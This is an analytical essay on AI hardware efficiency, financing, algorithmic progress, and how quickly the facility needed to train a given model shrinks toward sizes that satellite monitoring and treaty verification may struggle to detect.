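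Extropic, a competitor, has finished designing a chip called Z1. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) specifies that the chip will have 269,568 random bits and use less than one watt, and projects up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs on suitable tasks. Customers will get early access in 2027, so these are specifications and forecasts, not test results. Each chip has 215,904 adjustable connections. A trillion-parameter model has almost five million times as many parameters. Extropic also plans a cluster with a billion random bits, which would need about 3,700 chips. The chips alone would use less than four kilowatts.

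Thermodynamic chips may save energy only by working more slowly. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives a lower limit on the product of energy, time and error. For a machine at that limit, halving the energy at the same accuracy doubles the time, so a developer would need twice as many chips to finish the same work on time.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by sending a signal, or spike, only when an artificial neuron fires, so idle parts of the chip use little energy. This advantage shrinks as spikes become more frequent, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, and training a language model in the usual way keeps most of a chip busy.

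Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance when they are cold enough, often about four degrees above absolute zero. Their switches use very little energy, but a refrigerator has to remove the heat they produce. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room, and real ones need several times more. The circuits must therefore be hundreds of times as efficient as ordinary chips to save any energy overall. Large refrigerators are also more efficient than small ones, which favors large sites.

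If Wang and colleagues are right about their record, no thermodynamic, neuromorphic or superconducting machine had trained a model with a billion parameters.

### A better processor in the same building

Most of these technologies would replace only the processor, and Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40 percent of an AI data center's power. If the processors use a share p of the power and become g times as efficient, the site needs

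1 − p + p/g

of its old power for the same work. With p at 0.4 and a tenfold gain, that comes to 64 percent before any saving on cooling. Extropic's 10,000-fold gain would hardly help more than a tenfold one, because the other equipment would still need 60 percent.

The 64 percent figure may be too optimistic, since GPUs also spend energy on moving data. Lightmatter says memory access and data movement now use at least as much energy as computation. If arithmetic took half of a GPU's power, making it ten times as efficient would leave the site using 82 percent of its original power.

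Replacing the processor saves even less money. Memory makes up most of the component cost of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, make up only 13 percent. Because the total cost of a site also includes Nvidia's profit and everything besides the chips, free logic dies would reduce it by at most about 4 percent. A new processor could still save customers much more if competition forced Nvidia to lower its prices.

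### How far ordinary chips can still improve

Landauer's bound is the minimum energy needed to erase information. For one bit, it is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses roughly 250 million times as much energy for each operation. One operation erases many bits, but even if it erased 1,000, the chip would still use about 250,000 times the minimum.

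Ordinary transistors cannot get that close, because they have to switch reliably and charge the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes these losses for CMOS, the standard type of silicon chip. Its central estimate is that efficiency could improve about 200-fold over the chips of the time. If efficiency kept improving at the recent rate of 40 percent a year, chips would reach that limit around 2039, though the estimate is very uncertain.

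Any replacement has to compete with ordinary hardware that keeps improving. If efficiency rises 40 percent a year, ordinary hardware becomes ten times as efficient in about seven years. A technology that is ten times as efficient as today's GPUs but takes seven years to reach data centers would only match the GPUs of that time. It would also have to keep up with the falling price of ordinary chips.

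Reversible computing is meant to avoid Landauer's bound, which applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible chip keeps enough information to run each step backward and recovers most of the energy it used. But it has to switch slowly to lose little energy, so doing the same work in the same time takes more chips. Nobody has trained a large model on reversible chips.

If efficiency stopped improving and nothing replaced silicon, the power needed for training runs of constant length would grow as fast as compute. In EPRI's figures, compute grows fourfold each year while runs get 1.26 times longer, so power would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. After three years, the power needed for a training run would rise from 100 megawatts to 3.2 gigawatts, compared with 1.2 gigawatts if efficiency kept improving.

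Developers might not be able to afford that. If chips also stopped getting cheaper and spending kept growing 1.9-fold a year, compute and power would both grow 1.9-fold a year. The largest sites would expand almost as quickly as they have since 2019, but their computing capacity would grow more slowly than it has.

### Which combination makes sites smaller

The table applies the earlier assumptions, a constant budget with 40 percent of costs scaling with watts, to several kinds of new hardware.

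| What the new hardware does | Compute on the same budget | Power on the same budget | Power for a run of fixed size and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors ten times as efficient, rest of the site unchanged | 1.17× | 0.75× | 0.64× |
| Whole site ten times as efficient, total cost per operation a tenth | 10× | 1× | 0.1× |
| Half the energy per operation, but chips run at half speed and cost the same | 0.71× | 0.36× | 0.5× |
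| Whole site ten times as efficient, servers cost twice as much per operation | 0.81× | 0.08× | 0.1× |

The second row is roughly what Lumai advertises, a 90 percent cut in both power and total cost of ownership. If both claims held for a whole site, a developer with a constant budget would get ten times the compute and use the same amount of power as before. But a hidden project could do a run of fixed size with a tenth of the power and money.

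Analog memory may be the best candidate for cutting both energy use and hardware cost, because it could replace some of the expensive memory in AI chips as well as the processor. Flash also costs much less per bit than the memory GPUs use. Superconducting machines, which need refrigerators, and reversible machines, which need more chips, are more likely to save energy but make the hardware more expensive.

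The largest sites would shrink only if energy use fell sharply across the whole system while hardware prices stayed level or rose, as in the last row. A one-gigawatt site would then become an 80-megawatt one. The smallest site sufficient for a run of 10^25 FLOP would also shrink, from four megawatts in the earlier example to 400 kilowatts, although its servers would cost twice as much.

Even that drop might not last. If budgets kept growing 1.9-fold a year, the 80-megawatt site would be back at a gigawatt in about four years. The drop after vacuum tubes lasted much longer because designers could not get much more speed by adding processors. Photonics is now making it easier to add them. Lightmatter uses optical links to connect chips, and says connecting millions of them is the problem to solve today. It describes its photonic processor as a look ahead.

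## What could stop cheaper compute from becoming larger training runs

Even when power and chips are available, developers will use cheaper computing for larger training runs only while those runs are worth their cost and someone is willing to finance them. Governments and local residents could also stop the runs.

### What a tenfold larger run buys

Researchers usually write scaling laws as a formula for loss, a model's prediction error:

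loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. If a developer increases parameters and data in balance, the removable part shrinks roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.15), an exponent close to published estimates. Using ten times as much compute therefore removes about 29 percent of the removable loss. The next tenfold increase removes 29 percent of what is left, or 21 percent of the original amount.

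An older projection by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, shows similar returns on writing computer programs. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent, a 29 percent drop in failures. CSET expected a $1 billion model to reach only about 80 percent and a $1 trillion model 90 percent. But record scores had already passed those levels because people had found more inventive ways to use the models.

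The same thing has since happened on a larger scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. The growth rate of compute did not more than double then, so most of the acceleration must have come from reasoning.

Larger runs still seem to matter a lot. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 13 points on the index, so a developer that stopped enlarging its runs would gain about 6 points a year from better algorithms, instead of 14. This rough estimate assumes that all progress comes from training compute and algorithms.

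Customers also remain interested in the later points. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Some of that growth came from new products and wider adoption, so it doesn't measure the value of an extra point, but it would be surprising if scaling no longer raised revenue.

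Google DeepMind's own accounts are mixed. The investor Tunguz quotes its research executive Oriol Vinyals as saying after Gemini 3's release that he saw "no walls in sight". Tunguz took this as proof that scaling still works, but he also reports that Gemini 3 had as many parameters as Gemini 2.5. Vinyals credited better pre-training and post-training (the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions), which could mean better methods as easily as more compute.

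Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", so AI doing research is unlikely to be the main cause of the score. However, "more compute" can include extra experiments as well as a larger final training run.

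A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If he is right, a lab may soon learn more by using chips for AI researchers and their experiments than by adding them to the final training run.

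### Compute that goes elsewhere

The final training run already uses a small part of a leading developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many H100s could perform 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP in the 10^7 seconds of the earlier example. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 1.5 percent of that.

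OpenAI could therefore make its final run ten times larger without building more data centers. If it stopped enlarging the run, it could still need almost as many data centers as if the run had kept growing. Suppose a developer uses 2 percent of its compute for the final run and the rest for other research and customers. If the run stays the same size while everything else triples, total compute grows 2.96-fold, compared with threefold if the run also tripled.

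Public figures on how compute is split between training and inference (running finished models) are rough, but Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* says the two receive comparable amounts. Epoch AI expects them to grow together, because a better model can do more valuable work at a lower cost, which attracts more customers. It thinks growth in inference is unlikely to slow down training.

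When demand exceeds supply, cheaper compute may go to serving customers instead of larger training runs. In April 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand and that customers were running into usage limits and outages. A chip that serves customers earns money immediately, while one used for training may pay off a year later or never. A company short of both chips and cash therefore has a strong reason to use its next chip to serve customers.

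Google sells much of its compute instead of keeping it for its own training runs. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and the rest is split between Google DeepMind and products such as recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis criticizes Google for selling so much compute to Gemini's fiercest competitors under long contracts, with no way to get it back for its own researchers. Those competitors can train on the chips, so the industry may not do any less training. But Google would have kept more of the chips if it thought a larger run was always the best use of them.

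Rebound can be strong even when training runs don't grow. According to the investor site Fintool, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, apparently told a conference that "every efficiency we deliver gets consumed instantaneously". He described infrastructure as the limit on what the company could deliver, which covers products as well as research.

If final training runs stopped growing, developers would have less reason to concentrate their chips, since they can serve customers from many places. Large sites would probably remain because they are convenient to build and run, but an inspector could no longer infer much from a site's size about the models being trained there.

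### Run length and data

A developer that wants a model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives it more time, but also commits it to older chips and methods. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year. A run that starts T years before the deadline then achieves an amount of effective compute proportional to

T × g^(−T)

This is highest when T = 1/ln g. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is 4.2 and the best run length is a little over eight months. EPRI's upper limit of 14 or 15 months corresponds to a g of about 2.3. Developers can adopt some new methods partway through a run, so the best length is probably longer than the formula gives.

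A limit on run length does not make facilities smaller. Faster progress makes the best run shorter, and a shorter run needs more power for the same amount of compute. Shortening a run from 14 months to eight would raise the power needed by about 70 percent. If developers couldn't get that power, their training compute would grow more slowly. In EPRI's historical figures, if runs stopped getting longer and power kept growing at the same rate, yearly compute growth would fall from fourfold to about 3.2-fold.

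Data could be a harder limit. Under the loss formula, a balanced tenfold increase in compute needs about 3.2 times as much data. If a developer has no more useful data, the term B/D^b stops shrinking, and adding parameters cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^b. Further increases in model size then reduce the loss by smaller and smaller amounts.

Google does not seem to have reached that point. Alphabet had started pre-training Gemini 4 by July 2026 and called the run its "most ambitious" so far, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model produces its own training data this way, as long as someone can supply tasks and a reliable way to check the results. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute, so a shortage of text may change how developers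 use their chips without reducing how many they want.

### Who pays for the next site

The largest cloud companies used to pay for data centers mostly from their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. In July, Google's cash flow had just turned negative, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Alphabet still raised its spending forecast for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.

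Borrowing has filled the gap. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

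The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It also says AI investment may be helping to raise real interest rates worldwide. The Information's write-up of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, calls capital the primary bottleneck. Those companies are much smaller than Google or Microsoft and have less income to build with, so they would notice a shortage of capital first.

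Epoch AI makes the opposite case with a study of Anthropic. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Investors have since committed nearly that much in loans:

- $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.
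- About $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A company called Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's support, at 8.5 percent interest. The largest loan that Broadcom supported was $24 billion, at 5.75 percent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and notes that the lenders plan to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 in the same way.

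The interest rates support that conclusion. If the $24 billion loan had cost 8.5 percent as well, Anthropic would have to cover another $660 million a year, less than 2 percent of what it now spends on compute. More expensive loans would hardly slow it down, but a refusal to lend would, and the guarantees are weakest in that situation. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might miss its payments at the same time as Broadcom lost orders and the used chips lost their resale value. The Bank of England worries about this kind of connection. Loans made during a boom don't show how lenders would behave after a bad year.

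Spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, sustaining fourfold yearly growth in compute would require spending to more than double each year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to make the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

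But slower spending would not reduce the industry's power use for years. Suppose spending has been growing 70 percent a year, about the recent rate at the largest cloud companies, each dollar always buys the same number of watts, and equipment lasts five years. The equipment in use would have cost about 2.3 times the latest year's spending. If spending stopped growing, that total would rise to five times a year's spending within four years, so power use would still more than double. Even if spending fell by half and stayed there, power use would end up about 11 percent higher than at the start. It would eventually shrink only if spending fell by more than 55 percent.

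### A cap of 10^25 FLOP

Only a legal cap on the size of training runs would make more efficient hardware shrink the largest facility. Developers could not respond to cheaper compute with a larger run, so the elasticity of demand for any single run at the cap would be zero. In the one-cost formula, every gain in energy efficiency would then produce an equal saving in energy.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow a run one-tenth the size of the earlier example, using 2,500 chips and 4 megawatts for four months. This cap is ten times as high as the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The table shows what happens if chips keep getting 1.6 times as fast and 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year.

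| Years after the cap | Chips for the largest legal run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 4 MW |
| 2 | 980 | 2 MW |
| 5 | 240 | 0.74 MW |
| 10 | 23 | 0.14 MW |

If the cap left developers no reason to race and they spread each run over a year instead of four months, the number of chips and the power required would each fall by another two-thirds.

The draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips is less affected by this progress because it is set in H100-equivalents. However much hardware improves, 16 H100-equivalents would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But if chip performance grows 1.6-fold a year, a single chip will eventually exceed the limit, and inspectors would have to look for individual chips instead of clusters. Better algorithms are a separate problem, because each year they increase the capability of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

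Large data centers would remain under such a cap. It limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs or customers, and Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to today's AI. A legal one-gigawatt site built to serve customers could do a 10^25 FLOP run in about 11 hours and an illegal 10^26 FLOP run in under five days, so knowing where the site is would not be enough to enforce the cap.

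Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which inspectors would check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first this would probably require continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking, with fewer inspections. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

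### Local opposition

Residents can stop a particular data center more easily than they can stop the industry. Jamison predicted that the 2026 elections would push developers to less suitable places, which would move and delay projects. A developer can protect itself by spreading capacity across sites. Anthropic's five new sites have 168 to 430 megawatts each and come from several builders who already had land, permits and grid connections. Epoch AI points out that this lets Anthropic add capacity at several places in parallel. Losing one site would remove 12 to 30 percent of the planned capacity.

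Opposition to very large sites could make the biggest ones smaller. If every local government capped sites at 100 megawatts, Anthropic would spread the same capacity over 15 sites instead of five. Whether a single training run could still use all of it would depend on how well developers can train across sites. A national moratorium on new construction would do more, but developers could still install better chips in existing buildings or build abroad.

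### Which is most likely to happen

The table orders these changes from most to least likely before 2030. The order is a judgment, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

| Change | Likelihood | Largest single run's power | Total power | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs stop getting longer | High, perhaps already true | Grows faster, if anything | Little effect | New models train for no longer than their predecessors |
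| Compute goes to experiments and customers | High, partly happening | Slower growth, perhaps none | Keeps growing | Models improve while the compute in final runs stays level |
| Residents block sites | High for single sites, low nationally | Little effect | Moves elsewhere | Canceled projects do not reappear in other places |
| Lenders pull back | Moderate | Slower growth, perhaps none | Grows for several more years | Investors refuse loans that lack a supplier's guarantee |
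| Scale or data stops paying | Low to moderate | Stops growing, may later fall | Falls if customers also lose interest | A much larger model earns no more than the one before |
| Governments cap training | Low | Falls 90 percent from a run of 10^26, then 29 percent a year | Little effect if serving customers stays legal | The United States and China start to register each other's chips |

The likelier changes would mostly slow the growth of the largest run, and the change that would shrink it most is the least likely. But several changes could happen together. If an expensive new model disappointed customers, revenue would miss forecasts and lenders would become cautious. The developer would then need to earn as much as it could from the chips it already had, which it could do most quickly by moving them from training to serving paying customers.

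## How fast the facility for a given capability shrinks, and when it becomes hard to find

The smallest site that can train a model with a given capability would keep shrinking even if the largest sites stopped growing. Chips do about 40 percent more computation per joule each year, but the overall pace is uncertain because estimates of the yearly gain from better training methods range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. At those rates, training a model that now requires a 100-megawatt facility would require only 10 megawatts in somewhere between six months and nearly three years.

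### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody knows exactly how much compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2026 model, because nobody would pay for that training run. Researchers have to estimate it from existing models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to do this. Researchers can pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them, or they can fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time.

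In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several colleagues used language models from 2012 to 2023 to calculate that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Ho has since conceded that their equation wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimates, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth in efficiency might be as much as nine times slower.

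Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different equation. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained each generation in one way but at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

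e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k is based on only 12 models, and because k is in an exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

MIRI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. It drew trend lines through models at a dozen capability levels, and the rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16, and an average with subjective weights was about 60. Lines drawn through a handful of models can be badly wrong. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold gain per year if extrapolated.

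A commenter on MIRI's post objected that the result came from two unusually wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method unreliable. When asked for a forecast, the commenter expected the compute needed to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year. MIRI expected 20-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than the rate.

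*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put progress at three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measure different things. One is the 2024 estimate for pre-training, one is Amodei's guess, and the third, *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and adds that his guess might change from day to day.

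### Gains that small developers may not get

Some of the measured progress depends on how large the training run is. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

Their results, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, imply a total algorithmic gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs, of about 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over the same period may have totaled only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware.

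A site of a few megawatts is not small in this sense, since it can do a billion times that much computation and already benefits from the transformer. The result matters more for forecasts, because past rates may overstate how quickly the compute needed for today's capabilities will fall. As a developer trains larger transformers, their advantage over a hypothetical LSTM grows, but this doesn't reduce the compute needed for what transformers can already do. In one of the paper's examples, a series of growing models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

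The estimate for 2023 is uncertain because it extrapolates by at least four orders of magnitude from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP each. The experiments also left out better data and post-training. In a later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same, but developers change both. MIRI's method avoids having to choose a baseline because it compares real models of similar ability.

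### Copying from larger models

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text generated by other models.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. MIRI included them because a developer who is catching up can use existing models.

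MIRI's choice seems right for hidden facilities, at least as long as the project running one only wants to match a model it can already learn from. Distillation helps much less if the project wants to surpass every model it can access. If governments stopped frontier training, followers might catch up with existing models at MIRI's rate and then slow to something closer to the lower estimates.

### Is AI speeding up the decline?

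All these rates come from data that end in 2025 or earlier, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how much difference this makes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

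*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own research in October.

If algorithmic efficiency also improved at twice the pace, a yearly factor of 3 would become 9, because two years of progress would happen in one. But METR measured how quickly the best models improve, not how quickly the compute needed for older capabilities falls. The new methods also belong to Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. A hidden project would get the methods only after someone published, leaked or rediscovered them.

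Reasoning models could instead explain some of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of four measures of capability has sped up since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models. But the first of these models came out in September 2024, a year before METR's comparison period ended, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration after that period.

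AI already does more of the programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in spring 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a separate skill, choosing which experiments to run, on eight open-ended research tasks. A model or a human expert proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all on a single H100, for up to 40 hours of computing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results while reducing the compute used by a factor of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). That factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

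A group with few chips would benefit from an assistant like this, which cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did. The models are getting to good results sooner, but their final scores, regardless of the compute used, are not improving any faster than before. A single H100 may also be too small to reveal the most important improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Developers with large clusters will probably make most of the big discoveries.

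### From 100 megawatts to one

Suppose a developer needs 100 megawatts today to train a model with some capability. If later runs take just as long, the wait until a smaller site can do the same is

years = ln(power now / power later) / ln(yearly hardware gain × yearly algorithmic gain)

With a hardware gain of 1.4 times a year and no algorithmic gain, the facility shrinks to 10 megawatts in ln(10)/ln(1.4) = 6.8 years. Adding an algorithmic gain of 3 times a year raises the combined gain to 4.2 times a year and shortens this to 1.6 years. The table varies the algorithmic gain and keeps the hardware gain at 1.4.

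| Yearly algorithmic gain | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10 MW | Years to 1 MW | Years to 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Better chips only | 6.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 1.6× | Fixed data and model size | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 2.1× | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6× | Leading models, without distillation | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
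| 10× | Best guess including post-training | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 20× | Catching up, expected rate | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 60× | Catching up, highest estimate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Researchers disagree widely about the rate, but at every published rate in the table, the facility's power falls tenfold, to 10 megawatts, within three years. Even at the slowest rate, it falls to 1 megawatt in under six years.

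Most of the decline comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a project that could never buy newer chips would reach 10 megawatts in 2.1 years, only half a year later than one with the newest hardware. A research ban that completely stopped algorithmic progress would delay reaching 10 megawatts by more than five years. Making the run three times as long would cut power by as much as about nine months of progress at the combined rate of 4.2 times a year.

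The right-hand columns are the least reliable. Getting from 100 megawatts to 0.1 takes a thousandfold improvement, and a capability may need some minimum amount of computation whatever the method. Nobody knows what that minimum is for the capabilities that worry governments, though Byrnes's estimates for the brain suggest it could be low.

### Models that matched older ones with less compute

MIRI's comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart, provides a rough check. The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. Under the assumptions of the 10^26 FLOP example in the first section, the site needed for the run would have shrunk from about 3 megawatts to a 0.3-megawatt site with about 200 chips.

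The newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run despite being smaller. Alibaba may have shifted some compute from training to use, but the saving in training compute seems mostly real, because MIRI also compared the two models before they were trained to follow instructions and reason, and found them very close.

A comparison over a longer period gives a much lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute OpenAI's older methods would have needed to reach the same score implies that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

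According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, a frontier model, with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect the next generation to use less compute again.

These cases rule out a rate near zero, but they can't show whether the usual rate is 3 or 40. The comparisons probably exaggerate a little, because people choose such pairs when the newer model is impressive and developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. For planning, a government could reasonably assume a factor between 3 and 20 for capabilities that others have already reached. At those rates, it has 8 to 19 months before a 100-megawatt job fits into 10 megawatts.

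### What size is hard to find

Ten megawatts is a useful threshold because satellite images become unreliable for finding facilities below roughly that size. Koopmanschap and Barten equate ten megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents and conclude that governments could find most facilities of that size or larger if nobody is deliberately hiding them.

From the air, a data center is recognizable mainly by its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs far more of it than other buildings of the same size, but a 1-megawatt site needs about as much as many hospitals, hotels and offices. A 12-meter container can hold 100 H100-equivalents.

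There are also many more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which inspectors could visit one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. Electricity records don't narrow the search much at that size, because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10-megawatt mark is thin. It comes from a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centers or something else. In its test, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

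The figure is better evidence that outsiders can find a 10-megawatt site than that nobody can find a smaller one. The program missed four small sites, but one that found half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The test also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that gap. Intelligence agencies have better images than the public, and they can combine them with informants, sales records and building permits.

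Deliberate hiding can keep larger sites from being found. Koopmanschap and Barten say that governments could not completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Sales figures put a rough ceiling on the number of chips that could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have known owners too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for, and any one site probably holds few of them.

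### What 10,000 H100s can train

At 35 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A site at the edge of detection could supply a third of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run. That is one and a half times the figure Byrnes cites for GPT-4 and about five times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 13 times as much as this site could supply. The site is therefore too small to train today's frontier models but large enough to train models that were at the frontier in 2023.

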